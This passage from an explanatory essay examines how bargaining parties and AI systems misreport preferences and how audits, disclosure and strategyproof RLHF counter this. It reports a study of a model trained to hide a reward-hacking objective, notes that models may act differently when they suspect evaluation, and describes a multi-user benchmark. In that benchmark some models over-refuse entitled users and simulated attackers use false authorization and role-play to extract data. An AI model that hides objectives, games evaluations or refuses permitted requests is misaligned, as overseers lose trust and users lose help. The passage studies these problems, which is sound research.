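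Ability has a similar effect. A resident who never washes the upstairs windows may not care about them, or may be afraid of ladders. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) presents a way to learn from several people who all perform imperfectly. The method allows each person a margin of error and keeps every reward function that is consistent with all the demonstrations, instead of choosing one. This suits people who pursue the same goal with different levels of skill, but parties to a bargain want different things, so an arbitrator can't use one party's behavior to correct for another's mistakes.

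People may also act against their own interests. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who decide deliberately whether to start on an item but impulsively how long to continue. In one example, a user wants calm music while working but is easily distracted by a favorite singer. If the singer holds their attention for 60 minutes at a time and calm music for 20, a system that maximizes listening time will recommend the singer. The user can change this only by refusing the singer more than two thirds of the time, and each refusal gives up some enjoyment.

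Shirali proves that strategic behavior benefits only users who look far enough ahead. The others end up adapting to the system's goal. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click that has no other use, can greatly reduce how far ahead users need to look. In this case, users' strategic behavior gives the system a more accurate picture of what they want than their unguarded behavior would.

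### People who know that a system is learning from them

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people behave as they would if nobody were learning from them. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people and analyzed data from 657. Each participant listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. The player chose the songs at random, so differences in behavior could not come from differences in the recommendations.

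Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the system would give the most weight to their likes and dislikes, and others that it would give the most weight to how long they listened. Those told about likes and dislikes used the like and dislike buttons 11.7 times on average, compared with 6.4 times for those told about listening time. The researchers had also told half of all participants at the start that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. This half used the buttons 3.6 more times on average than the others and skipped more songs within the first five seconds.

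Cen and colleagues do not think that participants doing what they thought the researchers wanted fully explains the results. For example, people who were told that listening time mattered, but whose instructions did not mention the buttons, used the buttons less than people who were told nothing about the system.

In a survey afterward, about 47 percent of participants described adapting their behavior to algorithms in daily life, 28 percent did not, and the rest gave unclear answers. These percentages are rough because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the results varied considerably. One participant had "liked" a song they hated because they wanted more punk music. Others avoided "liking" songs they enjoyed so they would not get too many similar ones.

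*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) surveyed 100 users and found that 32 had engaged with or avoided content to try to change what other people see. Its theoretical model shows that when a system has learned too little about a minority's tastes, members of the majority can improve the minority's recommendations by showing more interest in niche items than they feel. If they overdo it, the system starts to misclassify them as members of the minority.

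People will also give up money to influence a system that learns from their behavior. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, used the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. Some of the 213 participants believed that their answers would train an AI system they would meet later. They rejected more offers of $1 to $3 out of $10 than participants who had heard nothing about training.

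In a second experiment, with 335 participants, the researchers tested whether people rejected unfair offers to get better ones for themselves later. They told one group that only other people would face the AI system. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as the people who were training a system for themselves. A bound that compares the cost of false behavior with what the person could gain from the system's decisions would not have predicted this unless it also counted the person's concern for others.

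Participants received 5 percent of their earnings from one randomly chosen round out of 24, so rejecting a $2 offer cost them less than half a cent on average. Treiman and colleagues note that people might behave differently with more at stake.

Later studies found the same pattern. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies in which people changed their behavior to instill routines in an AI system. Three further experiments in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) suggest that people do this more by intuition than by calculating their own gain. The University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025) describes twelve studies with over 13,000 participants, who also behaved systematically differently when AI was assessing them.

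An arbitrator can reduce these distortions by using behavior from before the parties knew that anyone would infer their preferences from it, such as last year's purchases. This works less well once people expect it. Participants in the survey by Cen and colleagues already used private browsing and separate accounts to keep some of their behavior out of the record.

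## Verifying declared preferences through audits, disclosure and inspection

An arbitrator who can trust neither a party's words nor its behavior can use *verification*, which means checking a declared preference against evidence that the party doesn't fully control, such as a letter confirming a job offer. Armstrong's second remedy, inspecting an opponent's code, history or reactions, is a form of verification. Even occasional checks can keep a party honest if it would lose enough by being caught in a lie.

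### How often an auditor has to check

Suppose a party gains 1 from a lie that nobody catches and loses 4 from a lie that an auditor catches. If the auditor checks each declaration with probability q and recognizes every lie it checks, lying earns (1 − q) − 4q = 1 − 5q on average. Honesty is at least as good as lying once q reaches 1/5. For a gain G and a loss L, this threshold is G/(G + L), so a heavier penalty lets the auditor check less often.

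An auditor that makes mistakes has to check declarations more often. If it catches only 80 percent of the lies it checks and wrongly condemns 10 percent of honest declarations, q has to rise to about 28 percent. An honest party then loses 0.11 on average, whereas it would lose nothing if the checks were perfect.

In bargaining, the penalty can't be arbitrarily heavy, because a party can walk away. When A divides one unit with B and both are risk-neutral, A can raise its Nash share from 1/2 to (1 + d)/2 by inventing an outside offer worth d. If an arbitrator who discovers the lie only corrects the figure, A still gets the half it would have received by being honest, so A gains on average from lying whenever the probability of detection, q, is below 1.

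The heaviest penalty that leaves A no worse off than disagreement is to give B the whole unit. A then gains d/2 from a successful lie and loses 1/2 from a failed one, so q must be at least d/(1 + d) to deter the lie. An invented offer worth 0.2 must be checked one time in six, and one worth 0.98 about half the time. The arbitrator can therefore concentrate checks on larger claims. The penalty also wastes none of the unit, and B has no reason to reopen the talks because B already has everything.

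Sometimes the arbitrator can't impose a penalty heavy enough to deter every lie. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, study how to award a prize when the winner faces only a limited penalty for a false claim. With few claimants, the best rule sets a floor and a ceiling on claims and gives the prize to the highest. With many, the best rule shortlists everyone above a threshold and a fraction of those below it, then draws the winner at random. Under both rules, exaggerating beyond a certain point brings no advantage.

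### When the check misses some lies

An auditor may catch a large lie but miss a small one. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, modeled this by limiting each kind of party to certain reports, some of which may be false. *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money* (2018) describes another model, in which a party can report anything but the arbitrator can detect and penalize some lies. Researchers have used both models to get around the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without payments.

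*Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (Strausz, 2017) restates Green and Laffont's main example with numbers. The example has three kinds of party. Suppose they are unions with enough savings to strike for one, two or three months. A union can exaggerate by one month without detection, but not by two. The arbitrator wants to award a higher wage to any union that could hold out for at least two months, and every union wants that wage.

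If the arbitrator accepts a report of two months, a one-month union will make that report too. The arbitrator can prevent this by requiring a report of three months. A three-month union can make that report honestly and a two-month union can make it by exaggerating, but a one-month union would be caught exaggerating that much. Every union then gets the intended wage, but only because the arbitrator tolerates the two-month union's lie, and no rule that rewards honest reports can achieve the same result.

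This is surprising because economists normally rely on the revelation principle, according to which, if any rule can produce a result, some rule can produce it with honest reports. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) explains that Green and Laffont found exactly when the principle holds under partial verification, a requirement they called the Nested Range Condition. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) states the condition as a chain. If one kind of party can pass as a second, and the second as a third, the first must be able to pass as the third. The unions violate this condition. Evidence that people can hide but not fabricate satisfies it, since someone with three job offers can show two, or none, but never four.

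When the condition fails, finding the best rule is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. This is true even with only two outcomes and parties who all have the same utility function.

Strausz's remedy is to separate what a party says from the evidence it must produce. The arbitrator can ask a union how long it could strike, and then require any union that answers "two months" to submit the records expected of one that could strike for three. A union that could strike for two months can do this by padding its records slightly, but one that could last only a month can't, so each union answers truthfully.

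Fotakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis (2015), in *Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?*, cite earlier research showing that partial verification is nearly useless if the arbitrator insists on honest reports. In many settings, a rule that makes every small lie unprofitable also makes large lies unprofitable, so catching only the large ones adds nothing. Fotakis and colleagues conclude that a useful check must detect even tiny departures from the truth, at least for some kinds of lie.

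### Checking only the claims that matter

Accurate checks can be expensive, so the arbitrator has to decide which claims to check. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) solved this problem for a single object that several parties want, when nobody can make payments.

Suppose a foundation has one grant for two laboratories. Each laboratory knows how much its work would be worth to the foundation, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Checking this value costs the foundation 0.08 per laboratory. Under the best rule, the foundation picks one laboratory in advance as the favorite. If the other laboratory claims a value below 0.4, the favorite gets the grant without a check. Otherwise, the foundation checks whichever laboratory claims more and awards it the grant if the claim is true.

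Neither laboratory can gain by lying, whatever the other reports. The laboratory that isn't the favorite can win only by passing a check. The favorite's claim matters only when the other laboratory claims at least 0.4, and then the favorite must also pass a check to win.

| Rule | Average value to the foundation, after checking costs |
|---|---|
| Give the grant to either laboratory without checking | 0.50 |
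| Always check the higher claim | 0.59 |
| Favor one laboratory | 0.61 |
| Know both values at no cost | 0.67 |

The foundation should favor a laboratory that it expects to do well, that it is less uncertain about, or that is more expensive to check. Being favored never hurts a laboratory, so it could benefit from being hard to audit. An arbitrator who used the same rule would give bargaining parties a reason to remain hard to audit.

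A similar approach works for decisions that affect everyone. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2019) considers a choice between a new policy and the status quo. Each party can cast a plain vote, which counts for a standard amount, or make a specific claim about how much is at stake. A specific claim can count for more, but the arbitrator deducts the cost of checking it.

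Suppose three boroughs are deciding whether to build a tram line. A plain vote counts as 2, and a claim counts as its stated size minus the cost of a check, which is 1. North claims a benefit of 6, which counts as 5, and South and East each cast a plain vote against. The total is 5 − 2 − 2 = 1, so the line goes ahead if North's claim is true. With a plain vote from North, the total would have been −2, so North's claim decides the outcome and the arbitrator checks it. If South instead claims a loss of 7, the total is 5 − 6 − 2 = −3. South's claim now decides the outcome, so the arbitrator checks South and not North.

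A false claim either changes nothing or triggers a check, and a borough that fails the check gets the decision it didn't want. Erlanson and Kleiner apply this idea to the European Commission, which requires merging companies to document any efficiency gains they claim. They suggest the Commission might do better to assume a standard gain for companies that document none, and to check larger claims only when they would change its decision.

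An arbitrator could assign a standard outside option to any party that offers no evidence of a better one. But the Nash division of a single unit changes whenever a declared outside option changes, so every claim above the standard would affect the result. Checking only the claims that affect the result avoids the most checks when the parties face a yes-or-no choice.

Fotakis and colleagues show that a large group needs few checks. In their *Power mechanism*, each outcome's chance of winning is proportional to its total declared utility raised to some power ℓ. When ℓ is 1, the arbitrator can draw one declared utility at random, with probability proportional to its size, and choose the outcome it refers to. The arbitrator needs to check only the voter who declared that utility. If the voter lied, the arbitrator discards the voter's report and draws again. Exaggerating a utility makes the arbitrator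 more likely to draw it and therefore to check it.

A higher power ℓ makes the best outcome more likely to win but requires up to ℓ checks at a time. If two outcomes have total utilities of 100 and 80, the better one wins 56 percent of the time when ℓ is 1 and over 99 percent of the time when ℓ is 23. With ten outcomes, 23 checks are enough to secure about 90 percent of the highest possible total utility, whether there are a hundred voters or a million. A voter can gain little, if anything, by lying. Without checks, no strategyproof rule can guarantee more than a tenth of the highest total.

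This guarantee depends on someone being able to check whether a declared utility is true. Fotakis and colleagues' most practical example is choosing a site for a facility, where each person's utility depends on their home address and an official can ask for proof of it. A party can't offer similar proof of its utility for a treaty. The unit of utility is also arbitrary, so a declared "7" is neither true nor false until the arbitrator fixes a common scale. Erlanson and Kleiner themselves say that verification suits hard facts, while the usual assumption that nobody can check private information suits preferences best.

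An arbitrator can use audits to stop a party from inventing an outside offer or overstating its savings. Audits are much less effective against a cautious party that claims to be risk-neutral. The arbitrator must also keep paying for audits even when they find nothing, because the parties stay honest only as long as they expect the audits to continue.

### When parties choose to show their evidence

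Sometimes no audit is necessary because the parties volunteer the truth. Suppose A's outside offer is worth 0, 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, and A can show it to B but can't forge one. A will show an offer worth 0.6. B can then infer that a silent A has at most 0.4, so A will also show an offer worth 0.4, and the same reasoning applies to 0.2. B can therefore infer that a silent A has an offer worth 0. Economists call this *unraveling*.

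Verification through disclosure can fail when disclosure is expensive, or when B doesn't know whether A can prove anything. It can also fail because the evidence exposes something else. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries on the verge of war over a territory.

Country 1 offers a division of the territory, and country 2 accepts or fights. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak. It could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point, which country 1 could then attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the general formulas in an earlier version, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022). Suppose, for example, that country 2 would win a war with probability 0.6 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. The territory is worth 1, and fighting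 costs each side 0.1.

A weak country 2 expects 0.2 from war and a strong one expects 0.5. Country 1 can offer 0.2, which only a weak opponent accepts, or 0.5, which both accept. If country 1 thinks the chance of a strong opponent is below 60 percent, its best offer is 0.2. A strong country 2 then fights, and the two sides together lose 0.2 that an agreement would have saved.

Inviting the inspectors doesn't help country 2. Suppose that if country 1 attacks the weak point, it gains an extra 0.05 and country 2 loses another 0.2. After the inspection, country 1 would offer 0.5 and then attack.

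| If country 2 is strong | Country 1 gets | Country 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| War | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Inspection, then an attack on the weak point | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Inspection under a binding agreement not to attack | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The division in the last row is the Nash solution, with war as the disagreement point. Both countries prefer it to war, but they can reach it only if country 1 binds itself before the inspection. A weak country 2 would also like to claim this division, so country 1 can't rely on country 2's word.

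If country 2 could prove its strength without revealing the weak point, the problem would disappear. A strong country would offer that proof voluntarily, and country 1 would take silence as a sign of weakness.

### Disclosing only to those who run the agreed program

To explain how country 1 can bind itself and how country 2 can know that it has, DiGiovanni and Clifton build on *program equilibrium*, which the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Players submit programs that act for them, and each program can read the others' source code before it acts. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs in which no player can gain by switching to a different one.

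The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and if one switches to a different program, the other's program defects. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so access to each other's code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

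DiGiovanni and Clifton add private information. In their model, all the agents agree on a program with these instructions:

1. Disclose your private information to every agent that runs the agreed program, and to nobody else.
2. If everyone runs the agreed program, carry out your part of the agreed outcome.
3. If one agent runs something else, join the others in punishing it.

Suppose agent j considers running a different program. The others still disclose their information to one another, so they can coordinate the punishment, and j learns nothing about them. Write x_j(t_j) for what j expects from the agreed outcome when its private information is t_j. Agent j has no reason to switch if the others have some joint punishment τ for which

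x_j(t_j) ≥ the most that j can expect when the others carry out τ,

whatever t_j may be. If every agent meets this condition, the agreed program is an equilibrium. DiGiovanni and Clifton also prove the reverse, that no equilibrium gives an agent less than this. The possible equilibrium results are therefore exactly the feasible ones that every agent finds at least as good as punishment. They include every efficient result that meets this condition.

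The requirements don't include Bayesian incentive compatibility. In an ordinary bargain, a party can pretend to be a different type, so the arbitrator has to make honesty worthwhile. Here an agent can withhold its information but can't misstate it, and withholding it requires running a different program, which triggers the punishment. A weak country 2 would prefer the strong country's share, but it can't disclose strength it doesn't have. In an earlier result by the economist Françoise Forges, agents could make conditional commitments but couldn't prove their private information, so the honesty requirement remained. When agents can prove their information, they can reach efficient trades that Myerson and Satterthwaite showed to be impossible for parties who can only make claims.

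The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the agents will choose. In the war example, the Nash solution would give a weak country 2 a share of 0.3, although that country would have accepted 0.2 without any inspection. Country 1 therefore prefers an agreement that gives 0.2 to a weak opponent and 0.6 to a strong one. Both agreements can be equilibria, so the countries still have to bargain over the program, although they no longer need to worry that a false report will distort its result.

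### Getting programs to recognize each other

Comparing code character by character is fragile because two programs that behave identically may differ in a comment or a variable name. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore describe a program that runs the other programs to see whether they would disclose and cooperate. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so with a small probability ε, each one cooperates without simulating the others. A shared random signal makes all of them do so together.

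An agent can still gain by deviating, but by at most u × ((1 − ε)^(−2) − 1), where u is the highest payoff in the game. With ε at 1 percent, that is about 2 percent of u.

Reading arbitrary code is much harder. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Analyzing that code proved so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it, and the organizers of a later tournament let programs simulate their opponents instead. Computer scientists have proved that no general procedure can determine from a program's code how it will behave in every case, which explains part of the difficulty.

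Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, point to a further obstacle. Modern AI agents are neural networks, and one network can extract almost nothing useful from another's millions of parameters. Lin and colleagues instead have language models write their strategies as source code, which other language models can read and respond to. The method worked in several simple coordination games and in a simulated foraging task. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) also reports that language models write programs that parse an opponent's code and adapt to it.

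A readable strategy shows what an agent will do in a particular bargain. For the agreement to hold, each agent must also prove that the program it has shown is the one that will act. DiGiovanni and Clifton add that anyone who reads an agent's full code may learn its private information before giving anything in return. They suggest keeping the strategy and the private information in separate modules, or placing copies of the agents in a secure box. The copies could inspect each other completely but report only what both programs had agreed to disclose. The box would erase its contents if a copy tried to send out more.

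### Hardware that releases information only on agreement

Such a box already exists in limited form as a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a computer that keeps the data it processes secret, even from the machine's owner. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes using one when an inventor wants to sell an idea, because a buyer won't pay for an idea without seeing it, but after seeing it can use it without paying.

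In their scheme, the inventor and the buyer each send an AI agent into the protected environment. The inventor's agent shows the idea to the buyer's agent, and they bargain over a price. The hardware releases the idea to the buyer and the payment to the inventor if both agents accept, and deletes everything if either declines.

Suppose an idea is worth 0.8 with the buyer's investment, and the inventor could realize half of that value without the buyer. Without protection, the inventor reveals nothing and gets 0.4, while the buyer gets nothing. Inside the hardware, the agents use the Nash solution, which gives the inventor 0.6 and the buyer 0.2.

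The hardware lets the buyer's agent verify the idea, but the division also depends on the fraction of the idea's value that the inventor could earn alone, which Stephenson and colleagues treat as known. If the inventor's agent could claim that this fraction was 90 percent instead of half, the Nash solution would give the inventor 0.76 of the 0.8. The parties would also need to bring evidence of their outside options into the protected environment, and of their attitudes to risk if these differ.

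The agents may also make errors. A cap on what the buyer's agent can spend limits the damage, and the inventor's agent can reject any offer that is too low. When the inventor's share is 60 percent, the cap lets the buyer tolerate errors about one and a half times as large and still expect a profit.

This approach also requires trust in the hardware. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have ways of extracting secrets from such processors. They propose splitting a secret among machines from several providers, so that nobody can read it unless a certain number of providers collude. This is safe only if the secret is worth less to the colluders than the penalties they risk. If the secret is worth more, the inventor should disclose only part of it.

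Cryptography offers an alternative to trusted hardware. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, one party can prove a statement without revealing why it is true. Country 2 might prove that its army was strong without revealing the weak point, and voluntary disclosure would then be enough. But the party asking for proof has to know which statements to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift, obtains proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little gasoline, and receives an elephant. Similarly, a bargainer who asks for proof of only a few preferences could miss others that matter.

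### Reading an AI system's objectives

Even if the problems of trust and secrecy are solved and an AI agent lets an inspector see everything, the inspector still has to find the agent's preferences in a neural network.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether people can uncover a language model's hidden objective. They trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score models during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. Those three could study the model's parameters and training data, while the fourth could only use the model through its ordinary interface.

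The experiment shows that skilled inspectors with extensive access can sometimes identify an objective that someone has deliberately planted, but a bargaining rule needs more information. In the division of one unit, A's share was a third if A's utility was √x and half if it was x. Both functions describe an agent that wants more, so the arbitrator could not choose between the two shares if the inspector reported only that objective. The finding would be enough for an ordinal rule in this case if the inspector could also establish what each party gets without an agreement.

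Inspectors can also observe how a model behaves in tests. But if the model suspects that it is being evaluated, the results are good evidence of what it does under that suspicion and weaker evidence of what it would accept in a real negotiation. The same difficulty arose in the music experiment, where people knew that a system was learning from them.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces a report, based on 25 expert interviews, on how advances in AI could weaken audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigations after incidents. A bargainer depends mainly on audits, because it has to know the other agent's preferences before the agreement takes effect.

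### What even a perfect inspection leaves open

An agent might not have a utility function for the inspector to find. If its choice between two agreements depends on the wording of the question, the inspector could describe accurately how the agent works and still have no single set of numbers to enter into the Nash formula. An arbitrator could choose one set by convention, for example by fixing the wording in advance, but the result would then depend partly on that convention, and the parties would have a reason to argue over which convention to use.

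In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026), DiGiovanni set out a broader model that doesn't assume agents maximize expected utility, can read each other's source code, or settle into an equilibrium. Agents can commit gradually and choose when to learn about each other's commitments. One example is a program that demands everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually give in, and otherwise insists on at least half. An agent that openly shows its willingness to concede will get nothing against such a program.

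This is a stronger objection to one-sided transparency than to conditional disclosure, because DiGiovanni and Clifton's program reveals nothing to an agent that hasn't adopted the same terms. But the program works only if the agents can recognize those terms in each other, and DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that independently trained agents may be unable to do this unless their developers coordinate. An agent that refuses to deal with anything it can't verify avoids exploitation but loses many worthwhile agreements.

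People can't let others inspect their minds directly, but they can show bank statements, contracts and rival offers. Conditional disclosure could therefore still help two companies that need to exchange confidential documents before agreeing on terms, though it can't show how much a parent would mind losing a weekend with a child.

People might send AI agents to bargain for them, and an inspector could examine those agents. The inspection would show what each agent is trying to achieve and which agreements it will accept, but not whether the person behind it wants the same things. If a cautious person instructs an agent to bargain as if the person were risk-neutral, a perfect inspection will confirm that the agent is risk-neutral, and the person will benefit from the instruction under the Nash solution.

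## AI systems that serve several people

A cautious person who tells their agent to bargain as if they were risk-neutral is lying through the agent. Other kinds of lies are possible when AI systems serve several people. If developers train one model on feedback from many people, any of them can give false feedback. If a team shares one assistant, a member can lie to it. If each person sends a separate agent to bargain, people can lie to their own agents, and the agents can lie to each other. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) calls this last arrangement a *delegation game*. It distinguishes failures of control, in which an agent doesn't serve the person it represents, from failures of cooperation between the agents.

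### How one rater can distort a model

Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Human raters compare pairs of outputs, a program estimates a reward function that fits their choices, and the developers train the model to produce outputs with a high estimated reward. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when raters want different things and answer strategically.

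In one model, each rater judges a fixed set of pairs of outputs. Every output has measurable features, such as humor or detail, and its reward to a rater is a weighted sum of those features. The program estimates each rater's weights from how consistently the rater prefers one kind of output to another. The aim is to maximize the raters' average reward.

Suppose one rater cares only about humor and another only about detail. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while answer B scores 0.75 on humor and 0 on detail. If both raters are honest, A's total reward is 1 and B's is 0.75. But the first rater can pretend to dislike detail as much as they like humor. This lowers A's declared total to 0.5, below B's 0.75, so the model learns to give B, and the first rater's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Kleine Buening and colleagues used examples like this to show that two published training methods,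 one maximizing the sum of the raters' rewards and the other the reward of the worst-off rater, are not strategyproof.

A rater's lie can harm the others far more than it benefits the liar. Suppose there are ten raters and the program accepts weights of up to 9. Nine raters give accuracy a weight of 1, and the tenth gives a weight of 1 to mentions of a certain brand. Answer A scores 0.98 on accuracy and 0 on everything else. Answer B scores 0 on accuracy, 0.1 on brand mentions and 0.99 on bullet points, which no rater cares about. If all ten report honestly, A totals 8.82 and B totals 0.1.

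The tenth rater now answers as if bullet points had a weight of 9 and nothing else mattered, so they almost always choose the output with more bullet points. B's declared total becomes 8.91, so the model learns to give B. The tenth rater gains 0.1 by lying, and the other nine lose everything.

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that a single strategic rater can make the model almost arbitrarily bad in this way under the method that maximizes the sum, even with unlimited data. Their worst case relies on the honest raters having much weaker preferences than the program allows. With a maximum weight of 2, the liar in the example could raise B's declared total only to 1.98.

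### What strategyproof training would cost

Making the training strategyproof can be just as harmful. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the highest possible average reward, or a tenth with ten raters.

The proof treats each output as a candidate in an election. A strategyproof training method is then a strategyproof voting rule, so Gibbard's theorems apply. The worst case resembles the earlier example of 1,000 voters with different favorites and the same second choice. If each of k raters values their own favorite at 1, the shared second choice at almost 1 and everything else at almost nothing, the second choice has a total reward of almost k. A random dictatorship picks one rater's favorite, which has a total reward of only about 1. Gibbard's 1978 theorem also allows votes between two fixed outputs, but these don't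 help when there are many possible outputs, because the second choice is unlikely to be one of the two. More data doesn't help either, because the problem would remain even if the program knew every declared weight exactly.

### Taking the median of the raters' weights

To avoid this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict what the model can do. They assume it can adjust the average level of each feature independently, so it could, for example, be funnier without being less detailed. Their method has five steps.

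1. For each rater, find the weights that make that rater's choices most probable.
2. Draw a region around these weights that very probably contains the ones the rater answered by.
3. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights. Repeat this for every combination of weights in the regions, which gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each way the model could behave by its reward under the least favorable of these medians.
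5. Train the model to behave in the way that scores highest.

Suppose five raters give humor weights of −3, −1, 1, 2 and 5. The median is 1, so the model should be as funny as possible. The median stays at 1 even if the rater at 5 claims 100 or the rater at −3 claims −100. When the program has the exact declared weights, only the sign of each median matters, so with an odd number of raters the method amounts to a majority vote on whether to maximize or minimize each feature. Majority votes between two options are strategyproof, so the method is too in this case.

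With limited data, an estimation error can change the sign of a median, which leaves some room for profitable lies. With high probability, the most that a rater can gain is proportional to

κ × √((d + log(k/δ))/n),

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater and δ is the small probability that the bound fails. The factor κ is large if a rater's comparisons reveal little about some behavior that the model might learn. The comparisons have to cover all such behaviors, not only the best one, because a liar could steer the model toward any of them. To halve the possible gain, the developers need about four times as many comparisons.

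The average reward falls short of the best possible by at most the sum of two terms. The first is proportional to 1/√k, where k is the number of raters, so it shrinks as raters join. The second reflects errors in estimating the weights and is proportional to k/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each rater makes. If the number of raters doubles, each rater must make about four times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing, which is about eight times as many in total.

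The claim that the shortfall disappears with enough raters and data also requires the median weight to approach the average weight. This happens if opinions are spread symmetrically, but not if they are lopsided. Suppose 60 percent of raters give humor a weight of 1 and 40 percent give it a weight of −3. The average is −0.6, so the model should avoid humor, but the median stays at 1 no matter how many raters there are. The method, like other majority votes, lets a majority with mild preferences overrule a minority with strong ones.

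Features of real text can also conflict, as detail and brevity do. The guarantee doesn't cover these conflicts, and it doesn't cover rewards that aren't weighted sums of known features.

Payments could let a system take strength of preference into account. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite several 2024 proposals for paying raters, which often extend Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auctions, but they consider payments impractical in many applications. Another 2024 proposal collects feedback over time and adjusts raters' influence according to their accuracy, which makes more sense for factual questions than for matters of taste. Other researchers look for training methods that still work when a limited fraction of the comparisons has been corrupted. That approach suits a group with a few malicious raters better than one in which every rater has a reason to exaggerate.

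### One assistant for a team

Team members can also make conflicting requests to an assistant after it has been trained. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 language models on three tasks that involve several users.

- **Conflicting instructions.** A chief executive might order a halt to a project while an engineer asks to continue it. The assistant has to choose which instructions to follow, giving priority to higher-ranking users, and then carry them out.
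- **Confidential information.** The assistant guards something like a salary database and may answer only authorized users. Some of the others claim false authorization, apply pressure or use role-play to get the information.
- **Scheduling.** The assistant has to find a meeting time that suits everyone who must attend. In half of the design, participants reveal their availability only when asked.

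Another language model simulated the users in the confidentiality and scheduling tasks. The table shows some of the results, scored out of 100.

| Model | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Protecting information | Serving authorized users | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
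| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 97.5 | 62.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

GLM-5.3 had the highest average of the 26 models. Some models protected information mainly by refusing too much. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, almost never leaked anything but often failed to help people who were entitled to an answer.

Scheduling was the hardest task, largely because it involved several people. Yang and colleagues repeated it with four models, using the same calendars but a single organizer who answered for everybody, and success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. Success fell by 3 to 28 points when a weaker model played the users.

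The presence of other users had mixed effects on confidentiality. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for protecting information fell by 20 points during conversations with several users and by 7 points during one-on-one conversations with the attacker. GPT-5.2 leaked information in 32 percent of one-on-one conversations with the attacker and in none when legitimate users were also present.

None of these tasks tests what happens when users misreport their utilities. Yang and colleagues fixed the users' utilities and priorities in advance, so the assistant never had to ask how much anyone cared about an outcome. The users' scripted lies were attempts to obtain information, for example by claiming a permission they didn't have.

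Such lies would still matter in a group decision based on rank. The highest-ranked person gets their way anyway, so they have no reason to exaggerate their preferences, but everyone else has a reason to impersonate them. An employee directory can expose an impostor, and Yang and colleagues recommend checking authorization outside the model instead of relying on the model's instructions.

The scheduling task is the closest to a bargain. Its rules treat the availability of required participants as a hard limit, so a required participant who falsely claimed to be free only at their favorite time would get that time whenever the others could attend. This is the lie in Armstrong's argument. The benchmark doesn't measure how well assistants would handle it.

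### Agents that misstate their price limits

When each person has a separate agent, the agents may lie. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), language models haggled over goods such as rice and soap. Each seller had a lowest acceptable price and each buyer a highest one, based on what they could get elsewhere. A false claim about such a limit misstates the value of disagreement, which is a way of misreporting utilities.

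In each of up to six rounds, both agents named a price and sent a message. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. That midpoint is the Nash solution if the named prices are the parties' true limits, so naming a price has the same effect as declaring a limit to an arbitrator.

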